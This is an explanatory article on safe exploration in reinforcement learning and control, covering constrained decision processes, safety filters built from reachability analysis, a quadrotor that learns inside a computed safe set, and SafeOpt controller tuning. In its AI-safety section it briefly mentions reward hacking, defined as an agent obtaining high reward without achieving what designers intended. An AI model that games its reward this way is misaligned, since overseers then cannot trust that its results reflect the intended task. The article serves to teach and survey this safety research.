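# Safe exploration in learning-based control, constrained reinforcement learning and AI safety

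## The problem of learning without catastrophic mistakes

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without its errors doing irreparable harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, takes an action, observes what follows and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over time.

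The agent starts with no data, so it must explore by trying actions with uncertain results and learning from them. A common method, epsilon-greedy exploration, takes the action with the best record so far on most steps and a random action on the rest. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting dilemma in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. The agent can act greedily on the data it has, or take an action that looks worse, and may be unsafe, to learn how the world responds. A bad guess in a video game loses some points and the game restarts, but a similar guess by a robot helicopter near the ground may destroy the helicopter.

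*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) argues that in high-risk environments, an agent cannot learn from its own experience alone which actions are catastrophic without trying them. An agent that explores at random must enter a bad state before it can mark that state as bad, and by then the damage may be permanent. The agent therefore needs some outside knowledge, such as prior information about the task, demonstrations or advice from a teacher. Methods for safe exploration differ largely in where this knowledge comes from and in how much harm they allow when it is wrong.

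Irreversible damage also violates an assumption made in much of reinforcement learning, that the environment is ergodic, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other. In an ergodic environment the agent can recover from every mistake, but it cannot recover from crashing a helicopter. García and Fernández describe a method by Moldovan and Abbeel that restricts the agent to policies that keep it able to return to its starting state, with a probability that the user chooses. The method still requires a prior belief about which moves the agent can undo.

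### Reward, cost and a limit

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever path led there. The agent seeks the policy π with the largest expected return:

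J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The expectation E averages over the randomness of both the environment and the policy.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a), a number separate from reward that measures harm or rule-breaking at each step, and a limit d on the expected total:

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

A designer can attach several costs to one problem, each with its own limit.

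Subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward and solving an ordinary MDP would be simpler, but the designer would have to guess how heavily to penalize harm. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns high reward by driving fast, which raises its chance of a collision. If the penalty is too small, the car will still drive too fast, and if it is too large, the car may hardly move. In a CMDP, the designer states how much cost is tolerable, and the algorithm looks for the weight on cost, called the Lagrange multiplier λ, that brings the policy within that limit.

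This works because cost adds up over time as reward does. If both use the same discount factor, the value of the combined signal r − λc is J(π) − λC(π), which ordinary reinforcement-learning methods can maximize. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this similarity to reward as one reason the formulation is popular. But mathematical convenience is a poor reason to believe that an expected total measures safety well. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a total can fail to capture violations that are rare but catastrophic, intolerable even in training, or impossible to represent with a smooth penalty.

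### Kinds of safety requirement

Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels of strength. At the hard level, every constraint holds at every time step. At the probabilistic level, each constraint holds with at least a stated probability p, and setting p to 1 recovers the hard level. At the soft level, the designer only discourages violations, through a penalty or a limit on expected total cost. The CMDP belongs to the soft level. Real systems often mix the levels. For example, a limit on motor output is typically hard, while a preferred flight corridor may be soft.

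A policy can satisfy a constraint at the soft level and still crash repeatedly, because the constraint limits only the average cost over episodes. For example, a delivery drone's policy might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing in each episode. If the designer assigns a cost of 1,000 to a crash and zero to everything else, the expected cost per episode without discounting is 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1, so the policy meets a limit of d = 1. Over 10,000 training episodes, the same policy crashes about 10 times on average, and its chance of avoiding a crash altogether is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or roughly 1 in 22,000.

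A policy that never crashes but scrapes a wall once in every episode, at a cost of 1, also has an expected cost of 1. An operator would hardly call the two policies equally safe, and stricter requirements distinguish them. In the table, F is the failure set, the states that the system must never enter (here, a crash).

| Requirement | Condition | Level in Brunke and colleagues | Crashes once in 1,000 episodes | Scrapes a wall in every episode |
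|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Expected total cost per episode ≤ 1 | Soft | Meets it | Meets it |
| Bounded probability of failure | Probability of entering F in an episode ≤ 0.001 | Probabilistic | Meets it | Meets it |
| Limit at every step | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 1 at every step, with certainty | Hard | Breaks it | Meets it |
| No failure at all | Probability of entering F = 0 | Hard | Breaks it | Meets it |

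Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven formulations, with finer variations. One requires the total cost of every episode, rather than the average, to stay within the limit. Another lets the limit at each step change over time, as speed limits change along a road.

The period a probabilistic safety requirement covers matters as much as the percentage. Brunke and colleagues apply the probability to each constraint at each time step. If a controller has a 99.9 percent chance of staying safe at each of 1,000 steps, and the risks are independent, its chance of completing the episode safely is about 37 percent. A bound for the whole episode is more useful but harder to work with. Wachi and colleagues report that most methods approximate it, and one approximation uses the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps.

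By that inequality, the CMDP's constraint on expected cost also limits the probability of failure. If each step in F costs 1 and the limit is 0.001, a policy that meets the constraint (again without discounting) has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure per episode. The strength of this guarantee depends on the limit. For a 95 percent chance of flying 10,000 episodes without a crash, the drone would need a crash rate of about 1 in 195,000. Even 10,000 episodes without a crash could not confirm that rate, because they would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. García and Fernández list the choice of threshold among the main drawbacks of constrained criteria, along with their failure to prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

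Some requirements apply to the state at each moment rather than to an average or a probability. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a robot hand holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Dropping one glass violates this requirement, even if the hand released every earlier glass safely.

### Violations in training and violations by the finished policy

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" allows two very different requirements. Training produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, πₙ. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that aim for safety after convergence, where only the final policy πₙ must satisfy the constraints, from methods that aim for safety during training, where every policy must.

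Safety after convergence is easier to pursue. The algorithm penalizes violations softly and lets the agent explore freely, so learning can be efficient, but the agent may do damage during training. Safety during training requires ruling out bad policies before the agent runs them. One approach restricts the agent to policies that the designer can certify in advance, which requires much knowledge of the environment. Another starts with a single safe policy and expands the permitted set only when the data confirm that the larger set is safe. This requires less prior knowledge, but the agent explores more cautiously.

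The ten crashes in the drone example come from a policy that already meets its limit. Early policies usually do not, so a real training run would probably involve more crashes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that many reinforcement-learning methods commit significant violations during training, particularly when the agent tries new states or actions. The same paper distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which allows the learned policy small constraint violations, from strict feasibility, which allows none. Even strict feasibility can still permit crashes in a CMDP, because it requires only that the policy's expected cost stay within the limit. The drone that crashes once in 1,000 flights meets this requirement.

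Whether violations during training matter depends on where the training takes place. In a simulator, a crash wastes some computing time. The organizers of the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition, which included a helicopter-hovering task, judged entries on performance after the learning phase, which was reasonable because the helicopters were simulated. On hardware, every crash is physical, which is why Brunke and colleagues want guarantees for the learning period as well as for the finished controller. A finished policy's low failure rate doesn't show how many failures occurred during training.

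### Control theory

Control engineers approached the problem with a model of the system, an equation that gives the next state from the current state, the control input and a disturbance. They often assume that the disturbance stays within known bounds, and use robust control to design one controller that works for every disturbance within them. Brunke and colleagues explain that the more uncertainty the engineer allows for, the more cautious the controller becomes and the worse it performs. Learning can reduce this loss of performance, since data from the running system can show that the real uncertainty is smaller than the engineer first assumed.

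This community also worked out why satisfying every constraint now is not enough. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that a later violation may already be unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a single-lane track, with a wall 15 metres ahead. If its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second each second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the driver does, even though it has not yet violated any constraint.

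The safe set excludes such states because it contains only those from which some course of action avoids the failure set forever. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls the largest achievable safe set the viability kernel. Once engineers compute a safe set from their model, they can build a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead out of the set. The filter does not depend on how the policy works, so the policy can even be an untrained neural network that proposes arbitrary actions.

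When a checker supervises a learned policy, the difficulty shifts to making the checker reliable. *Physical AI* (2026) requires the checker to have valid constraints, respond in time, and not fail for the same reasons as the policy. Reinforcement learning does not provide any of this by itself. In a comparison of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without a model of the system, as having no intrinsic guarantees. They class constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) as a relaxed formulation of safety, which replaces strict guarantees of staying in the safe set with limits on probability or on average performance.

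### Constrained decision processes and safe reinforcement learning

The CMDP came from operations engineering. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) studied how a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, can optimize one while keeping the others within limits. Averages suit such problems because a network that drops one packet in 1,000 is working well, and the sender can retransmit the packet. The formula is the same when the loss is a drone or a person, but averaging is much harder to justify.

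Reinforcement-learning researchers studied the damage done by exploration as a problem in its own right. In 2012, García and Fernández asked in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* how to avoid, or at least minimize, this damage in dangerous, high-dimensional environments. Their algorithm started from a robust but mediocre behaviour and improved it. They tested it on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management.

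Their 2015 survey divided the field's methods into those that change what the agent optimizes and those that change how it explores. To illustrate the first group, the survey uses Heger's example of two policies, one with an expected return 1 point higher than the other's but a worst-case return 266 points lower. An agent that maximizes expected return chooses the first policy, while one that maximizes worst-case return chooses the second. However, a worst-case learning rule proved extremely pessimistic when Gaskett tested it in a simulated world with a cliff.

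An agent's exploration can be changed by giving it outside knowledge or by using a measure of risk to guide it. Good initial knowledge protects the agent at the start, but the agent improves by exploring situations that this knowledge doesn't cover, where it again has no information on how to act. García and Fernández conclude in their survey that good initial knowledge is not sufficient, and that something must also guide the exploration that follows.

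### AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the question to researchers concerned with more general AI systems. It lists safe exploration as one of five research problems, alongside side effects, reward hacking (obtaining high reward without achieving what the designers intended), oversight that is impractical to apply often, and differences between the training environment and the real one. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The paper classes safe exploration as a problem that remains even when the designer has specified the correct objective, because the agent can do harm through lack of knowledge even if the objective correctly penalizes that harm.

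Engineers often prevent catastrophic mistakes by hard-coding rules that override the learned policy, such as one that makes a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works where few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They doubt that it extends to an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, because nobody could list every way to fail. They also do not expect more sophisticated exploration to be safer, because an agent that follows a coherent but bad plan over a long period may do more harm than one that acts at random.

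"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposes six remedies for unsafe exploration, most of which already existed in some form. One is a risk-sensitive objective, which makes the agent optimize its worst-case outcome, keep the probability of a very bad outcome small, or avoid high variance in its outcomes. At the time, researchers had not yet tested such methods with deep neural networks. A risk-sensitive objective changes how the agent uses information about danger but does not provide any, so it cannot prevent a first encounter with a hazard that nothing in the agent's data suggests.

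The other remedies rely on outside information. Expert demonstrations can show the agent near-optimal behaviour and keep later exploration close to it. Simulation lets the agent make mistakes where they are harmless and then act more cautiously in the world, although no simulator captures a complex situation fully. Bounded exploration lets the agent act freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm, such as the air well above the ground for a quadcopter. Trusted policy oversight uses a model of the environment to permit any action from which a trusted policy could still recover, so an aircraft may dive as long as it can pull out in time. These last two methods closely resemble the safe set in control engineering, and they likewise require either a region that there is good reason to consider safe or a model that can predict what recovery would take.

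Human oversight, in which a person checks potentially dangerous actions, requires no such model. But an agent may take too many exploratory actions for people to review, or take them too fast for people to judge. Amodei and colleagues concluded that the agent would have to recognize which actions are risky enough to refer to a person, and would need something safe to do while it waits. They also suggested building a set of toy environments with conceptually different pitfalls, both physical and abstract, so that an agent could not do well by learning to avoid only one kind of disaster.

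## A quadrotor that learns inside a computed safe set

Engineers can often use a model based on physics to predict whether a machine could still recover from a mistake. For a small helicopter, they know how gravity acts on it and roughly how hard its motors push. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) used an approximate model like this to keep a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, from crashing while it learned to fly.

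Earlier experiments of this kind had relied on safeguards outside the controller. A pilot stood ready to take over a learning helicopter by remote control, a car practised power slides on an empty test track, and a quadrotor flew aerobatics inside a safety net. Fisac and colleagues wanted to build the protection into the controller itself, in a form that would work with any learning algorithm and intervene only when safety required it.

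### From a physical model to a safe set

The method starts from an equation for how the state changes over time:

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

Here x is the state, u is the control input, and d is a disturbance that stands for everything the model leaves out. In vertical flight, the state consists of the altitude h and the vertical speed v, and the equation becomes:

ḣ = v

v̇ = k·u − 9.8 + k₀ + d(h, v)

The input u is the motor thrust, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Fisac and colleagues found the constants k and k₀ by running the motors while the quadrotor sat on a scale and recording how much the scale's reading dropped. They did not know d but assumed it stayed within a bound, at first ±1.5 m/s² at every altitude and speed.

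The quadrotor had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. This requirement can be represented by a margin function l(x) that is negative in the failure set and otherwise gives the distance from failure. A suitable choice is l = min(h, 2.8 − h), the distance from height h to the nearer of the floor and the ceiling. This margin ignores speed, so a quadrotor 1 m above the floor has the same margin whether it is hovering or falling at 10 m/s.

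The safety value function V(x) takes the future into account. It is the lowest margin that the system will ever reach from state x if the controller always chooses the best action and the disturbance always takes the most harmful value within its bound:

V(x) = inf_β sup_u inf_{t ≥ 0} l(x(t))

Here β is a rule that determines the disturbance from the control inputs so far. The formula treats the problem as a game between the controller and the disturbance. As in robust control, it assumes the worst-case disturbance, although real turbulence is not adversarial. The safe set consists of all states where V(x) ≥ 0.

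### Braking before a wall

A car approaching a wall is simple enough to work out by hand. Let s be its distance from the wall in metres and v its speed. The brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², and a disturbance, such as a slope or a tailwind, can reduce this by at most D. The margin is the distance s. The best action is to brake fully and the worst disturbance is a constant D, so the car travels v²/(2(5 − D)) metres before it stops, and the lowest margin it reaches is:

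V(s, v) = s − v² / (2(5 − D))

At 10 m from the wall with no disturbance, the car can stop from a speed of at most 10 m/s, where V is zero. If D is 1 m/s², the maximum safe speed falls to √80, or about 8.9 m/s. If the car then learns from data that the disturbance is at most 0.2 m/s², the maximum safe speed rises to √96, or about 9.8 m/s.

If the disturbance doesn't occur, a car that allows for it stops earlier than it needs to. A car that starts braking at 8.9 m/s because it allows for a disturbance of 1 m/s² stops 2 m short of the wall when there is none. With the tighter bound of 0.2 m/s², it stops 0.4 m short.

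A bound that is too tight is far more dangerous than one that is too loose. If the car relies on the bound of 0.2 m/s² and begins to brake at 9.8 m/s, but the real disturbance is 1 m/s², it needs 12 m to stop and hits the wall at 4 m/s. The safe set therefore guarantees safety only if the real disturbance stays within the bound.

### Computing the value function

Few systems have a formula as simple as the car's, so engineers compute V numerically, with a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The method works backwards in time over a grid of states. With no time left, the lowest future margin is simply the present one, so V(x, T) = l(x). At a time step Δt earlier, either the present margin is the lowest or a lower one comes later:

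V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x + f(x, u, d)Δt, t + Δt) }

As Δt approaches zero, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs differential equation (strictly, a variational inequality). The computer keeps stepping backward in time until the values inside the safe set stop changing.

The value function also determines the fallback policy, which in each state x takes the safe action κ*(x) that raises V fastest, or lowers it most slowly, under the worst disturbance. Fisac and colleagues apply whatever action the learner proposes if V(x) > 0, and κ*(x) otherwise.

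The rule works because the state changes continuously, so it must reach the boundary of the safe set before it can leave, and the safe action keeps it from crossing there. If the quadrotor starts in the safe set and the disturbance stays within its bound, the quadrotor satisfies the constraint throughout training. This is the hard level of safety in Brunke and colleagues' classification.

Such a guarantee covers only certain conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where the domain includes limits on the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can apply.

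### Learning the disturbance from flight data

Fisac and colleagues replaced the fixed bound, which the designer has to guess, with an estimate from flight data.

At each moment, the computer compares the acceleration it measures with the acceleration that the model predicts. The difference is a noisy sample of the disturbance d at the current altitude and speed. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function together with its uncertainty at each point, turns these samples into an estimate for every state. Its prediction is precise near states that the quadrotor has visited and vague elsewhere. The new bound at each state is:

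d̄(x) ± 1.96·σ(x)

Here d̄ is the predicted disturbance and σ is its standard deviation, so the interval contains the true value with 95 percent probability. The computer then solves for V again with the new bound. The interval is usually narrower than the original guess in well-explored regions, so the safe set can grow.

The 95 percent applies to each state separately, so the probability that the bound holds at every state in the safe set can be much lower. Fisac and colleagues proved that safety only requires the bound to hold at all states that share a single value of V between the present one and zero. The system must pass through that value to reach failure, and the fallback policy can keep V from falling below it. For the car, it would be enough for the bound to hold at every combination of distance and speed that leaves, say, exactly 2 m to spare.

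Between updates, new measurements may contradict the bound, so the computer keeps recalculating the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound in use. If that probability drops below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over even if V is still positive.

For example, suppose the car's bound of ±0.2 m/s² comes from an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and new measurements then move the estimate to 0.15. The probability that the true disturbance lies within the bound falls from 95 percent to about 69 percent. If the threshold is 80 percent, the car brakes at once.

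Braking early can keep the car from hitting the wall even when the bound is wrong. At 15 m from the wall and 9.8 m/s, the car's value function still gives a margin of 5 m, so the basic rule would let the learner continue. If the measurements trigger braking there, the car needs 12 m to stop under the real disturbance of 1 m/s², which leaves it 3 m short of the wall.

This check covers only the current state. When it triggers the fallback, the safe action maintains or raises V at that moment with at least the calculated probability, but this guarantee does not extend to the rest of the flight. Fisac and colleagues also derived a stronger check, which estimates the probability that the bound is correct across a whole contour of V. They did not use it in flight because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at once. They describe the local check as a useful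 heuristic when the conditions for the global guarantee do not hold.

### Three flight experiments

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on two models of quadrotor in a room with a motion-capture system, which measured their positions. An onboard controller kept each quadrotor level and stopped it drifting sideways, so the learner controlled only vertical flight. The learner used policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights of a control rule in the direction that improves performance. A laptop ran both the learner and the safety controller.

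In the first experiment, the learner started with all its weights at zero and had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m, just above the floor. The safety controller used the fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s², without a Gaussian process or online checks.

The quadrotor never crashed, although it started in mid-air and immediately went into free fall. When it reached the boundary of the safe set, the fallback policy commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor slowed and hovered close to the ground. For a while, control alternated rapidly between the learner and the fallback policy near the boundary. This slowed learning, because flight under the fallback policy provided little information about the learner's own commands. After about 40 seconds, the learner got the quadrotor to climb towards its target. By 60 seconds, the quadrotor was roughly following the planned path, and the fallback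 policy took over only during steep descents.

The second experiment added the Gaussian process and the online check, and started the learner from hand-tuned weights. After 10 seconds of flight, the computer used the data to estimate a new disturbance bound and took about 2 seconds to compute a new safe set. With so little data, the new set was too permissive. But the measured disturbances then repeatedly came close to the edge of the new bound, and each time the fallback policy kept the quadrotor away from the ground. Another estimate from 20 seconds of data produced a safe set between the first two in size. The quadrotor then resumed its task, and the online check did not trigger again.

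The second experiment is more informative about learning a safe set. The first shows that a conservative bound can protect a completely untrained policy, which the theory already predicts if the bound is correct. In the second, the estimate was wrong, and the system responded before the error led to a crash. The quadrotor eventually flew outside its first, conservative safe set, but its entire flight stayed inside the last set computed, including the part flown before that set was computed.

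In the third experiment, a lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path with a fixed bound of ±2 m/s². At about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a fan near the floor, angled slightly upwards. Without the online check, the quadrotor flew into the airflow and struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, the fallback policy took over when the measurements stopped matching the model, and the quadrotor avoided the disturbed region for the rest of the flight.

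In the third experiment, the fan's effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so weak discrepancies appeared before strong ones and the online check had time to work. The theory similarly assumes that the disturbance cannot change abruptly between neighbouring states. A sudden gust close to the floor could leave no time to respond. Fisac and colleagues report individual flight paths rather than crash rates over many flights, so the experiments demonstrate how the method works but provide little evidence of how often it would fail.

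The quadrotor's designers also started with a good deal of knowledge: an equation of motion, an accurate measurement of the quadrotor's state, an initial bound on the disturbance, and a set of states they could already defend as safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* notes that safe learning with Gaussian-process models generally needs a rough model of this kind, an initial safe set, and a backup controller.

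### The cost of more state variables

Vertical flight needs only two state variables, but fully describing a quadrotor's flight takes 13: three for position, four for orientation, three for velocity and three for rates of rotation. Each extra variable multiplies the number of grid points at which the computer must calculate V.

With 81 grid points per variable, the cost grows as follows:

| State variables | Grid points |
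|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 |
| 3 | about 530,000 |
| 6 | about 280 billion |
| 13 | about 6 × 10²⁴ |

One copy of the six-variable grid, at 8 bytes per value, would take more than 2 terabytes, and no computer could store the 13-variable grid. According to *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), grid methods give accurate solutions but are typically tractable only for systems with fewer than six state variables.

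Fisac and colleagues acknowledged that both reachability analysis and Gaussian processes scale poorly, so they kept their examples small. They pointed to methods that split a large system into smaller, loosely connected ones and solve each separately. These methods can be exact, but only if the system separates this way. For more general systems, researchers have turned to neural networks.

### Neural approximations of the value function

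DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time as input and outputs an estimate of V. An exact value function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at every point, so the network is trained to reduce the residual, the error left when its output is put into the equation. Each training step measures the residual at randomly sampled states and times and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Training begins at the end of the time horizon, where V equals the margin, and gradually works backwards.

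The network avoids storing a grid, but Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, found that its output could differ greatly from the true value function even when the average residual was small. They therefore also trained the network on approximate values. From each of many sampled states, they simulated a large number of control sequences, kept the one whose smallest margin was largest, and used that margin as a training example. They reported more accurate and stable results than earlier neural methods on systems that included a 13-variable quadrotor and a 40-variable network of interacting components.

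If the network's value is too low, the filter intervenes too early, but if it is too high, the network may label an unsafe state as safe, and the filter may not intervene until recovery is impossible. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that DeepReach penalizes both kinds of error equally. They changed the training to penalize overestimates more heavily and to aim for a value slightly below the true one, by an amount that depends on a chosen safety margin ε. A network trained only to avoid overestimates could succeed by labeling every state unsafe. This happened in one of their tests, so they added a term to the training objective to prevent it.

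In a simulated encounter between two aircraft with three state variables, ConDR labelled 0.09 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.22 percent for DeepReach. With six variables, the figures were 0.06 percent for ConDR and 1.23 percent for DeepReach. Even these small errors matter, because a filter uses the value function at every step of a flight, and one wrong label near the boundary can cause a collision.

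Givens and colleagues therefore also used each network as a safety filter in simulation and counted collisions. In the first two rows of this table, the other aircraft followed a learned strategy for causing a collision.

| Simulated system | State variables | Starting states | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative coordinates | 3 | Verified safe | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
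| Two aircraft, absolute coordinates | 6 | Verified safe | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | Not verified | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor and an obstacle | 13 | Not verified | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR had the fewest collisions in every setting, but nearly 8 percent of its flights in the second row still ended in one. All of these flights began in states from which the aircraft could avoid a collision, so a filter with the exact value function should in principle have prevented every collision. The physical problem is the same as in the first row, but the network receives six coordinates instead of three, so the increase in collisions probably reflects the difficulty of approximating the value function. In the last two rows, nobody can compute the true safe set, and some of the collisions may have been unavoidable.

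Givens and colleagues proved that the exact solution of their modified equation never labels an unsafe state as safe. The proof does not cover the trained network, which solves the equation only approximately and leaves a residual. If the residual stayed below a limit δ everywhere, they could restore the guarantee by raising the filter's intervention threshold by an amount that depends on δ. They estimated δ from 200,000 random points. With 99.9 percent confidence, the residual is below this estimate on 99 percent of the sampled region, but the remaining 1 percent could lie close to the boundary of the safe set, where the filter has to decide whether to intervene.

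The safety margin also gave some protection against a wrong model. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuing aircraft faster and the other aircraft slower than the filter's model assumed, the collision rate stayed about the same until the change in speed roughly equalled ε, and then rose. A larger ε tolerated a larger change but made the computed safe set less accurate. Similarly, in the braking example, a wider bound on the disturbance protects against more errors but lowers the permitted speed.

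A guarantee for the trained network itself requires checking every point in the region, which random sampling cannot do. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver that analyzes the network's formula over the whole continuous region to find any point where the residual exceeds a chosen limit. If the solver finds one, the method trains the network further near that point and searches again. If the solver proves no such point exists, the true value lies within a known distance ε of the network's output at every state. An engineer can then count a state as safe only if the network's value is at least ε.

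This restores the kind of guarantee Fisac and colleagues wanted, again only if the model and the disturbance bound are correct. But the search is computationally demanding, and the system Solanki and colleagues work through has only two state variables, position and velocity, few enough for a grid to handle easily.

Tests of accuracy now cover much larger systems than proofs of correctness do. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions, and a demonstration on a small racing car whose controller receives more than 16,000 numbers as input. Researchers have also used neural safety value functions for walking robots, manipulation and air traffic control, according to Oh and colleagues. However, *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time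 Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) cautions that such approximations generally have no guarantee of correctness. For a 13-variable quadrotor, an engineer can therefore have a filter that prevents many collisions in simulation and a statistical estimate of its errors, but not yet the proof that was available for two variables.

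## Tuning a quadrotor controller through tests predicted to be safe

Reachability analysis needs an equation for how a machine moves, and it takes more computation with every added state variable. An engineer who only wants to tune an existing controller doesn't need the equation. The engineer can test complete controllers on the machine, score each test, and use the scores to predict which untried controllers would also perform acceptably. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for this kind of tuning that runs only tests it predicts to be safe.

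Ordinary Bayesian optimization, a standard way to find good settings in few tests, is not limited to tests predicted to be safe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) point out in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* that its most informative tests usually lie far from the original controller, so it often tries unstable controllers early on.

### Expanding from a safe start

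Let x be a setting, such as a pair of controller gains, and f(x) its true performance, which is unknown in advance. Testing x gives f(x) plus noise. SafeOpt searches for the setting with the highest performance, but every setting it tests must perform at or above a safety threshold, h. The user supplies one or more settings that meet the threshold, which may perform poorly.

After each test, SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to all the results so far. Fisac and colleagues used the same kind of model to learn a bound on disturbances. The model depends on a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the performance of one setting is related to that of another. For each setting, the model gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and SafeOpt uses them to compute a lower and an upper bound on performance:

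l(x) = μ(x) − √β·σ(x)

u(x) = μ(x) + √β·σ(x)

A larger β gives more conservative bounds. SafeOpt also keeps the bounds from earlier rounds and uses the tightest ones, so the interval for a setting never widens.

The algorithm then relies on a second assumption, that performance changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings. If x is already in the safe region, SafeOpt adds every setting x′ for which:

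l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here d is the distance between the two settings. Suppose the threshold is 0, the maximum slope L is 2, and the lower bound on performance at x = 0 is 2.5. Performance can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot drop below the threshold within 2.5/2 = 1.25 units of x = 0. SafeOpt can certify every setting in that range as safe without testing them.

SafeOpt then chooses which setting to test next. A setting is worth testing if it might be the best one, meaning its upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound in the safe region. It is also worth testing if a good result would certify settings outside the current safe region. Among the settings that meet either condition, SafeOpt tests the one with the widest interval.

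In the example, suppose performance lies between 2.5 and 3.1 at x = 0, and between 0.5 and 2 at x = 1. The setting x = 1 cannot be the best, because its upper bound is below the lower bound at x = 0. But if its performance were 2, SafeOpt could certify settings up to x = 2, past the safe region's current edge at 1.25. Its interval is also wider than the one at x = 0, so SafeOpt tests it. If the result raises its lower bound to 1.4, the safe region grows to x = 1.7.

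A simpler rule would always test the safe setting with the highest upper bound, which here means returning to x = 0. Sui and colleagues compared the two rules on 100 random functions, with 100 starting points for each. SafeOpt found better settings on average. The simpler rule sometimes skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe region and got stuck at a local optimum.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

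Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all tests in a run meet the threshold and SafeOpt eventually identifies a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The user chooses δ and ε.

The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe, that the slope never exceeds L, and that the noise is bounded. It also assumes that the function has a bounded norm in the space of functions that the kernel defines, which roughly means that the function varies no more sharply than the kernel allows. The user has to know B, the bound on the square of this norm.

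Even when all this holds, the proof needs very wide confidence intervals. It sets β at round t to:

βₜ = 2B + 300·γₜ·log³(t/δ)

The quantity γₜ measures how much t tests can reveal about the function. Even if B were zero and γₜ only 1, the bounds at the thirtieth test with δ = 0.05 would lie about 280 standard deviations from the mean, so the safe region would hardly grow. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 standard deviations for their quadrotor, which is practical but far too narrow for the proof to apply.

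Sui and colleagues also ran SafeOpt on recorded data, where its assumptions held only approximately. In one test, it recommended films using a set of real ratings. The threshold was the average rating, and SafeOpt very rarely chose a film that the user had rated below it. The team reported similar results for data on spinal-cord stimulation in injured rats, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful.

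### Safe settings that remain out of reach

Suppose the settings between x = 3 and x = 4 are unsafe, and the best setting is x = 5. To certify x = 5 from a setting below 3, SafeOpt would need a lower bound there high enough to allow for the steepest possible fall over the whole distance. That bound would also certify the unsafe settings in the gap, since they are closer, so a correct bound can never be that high.

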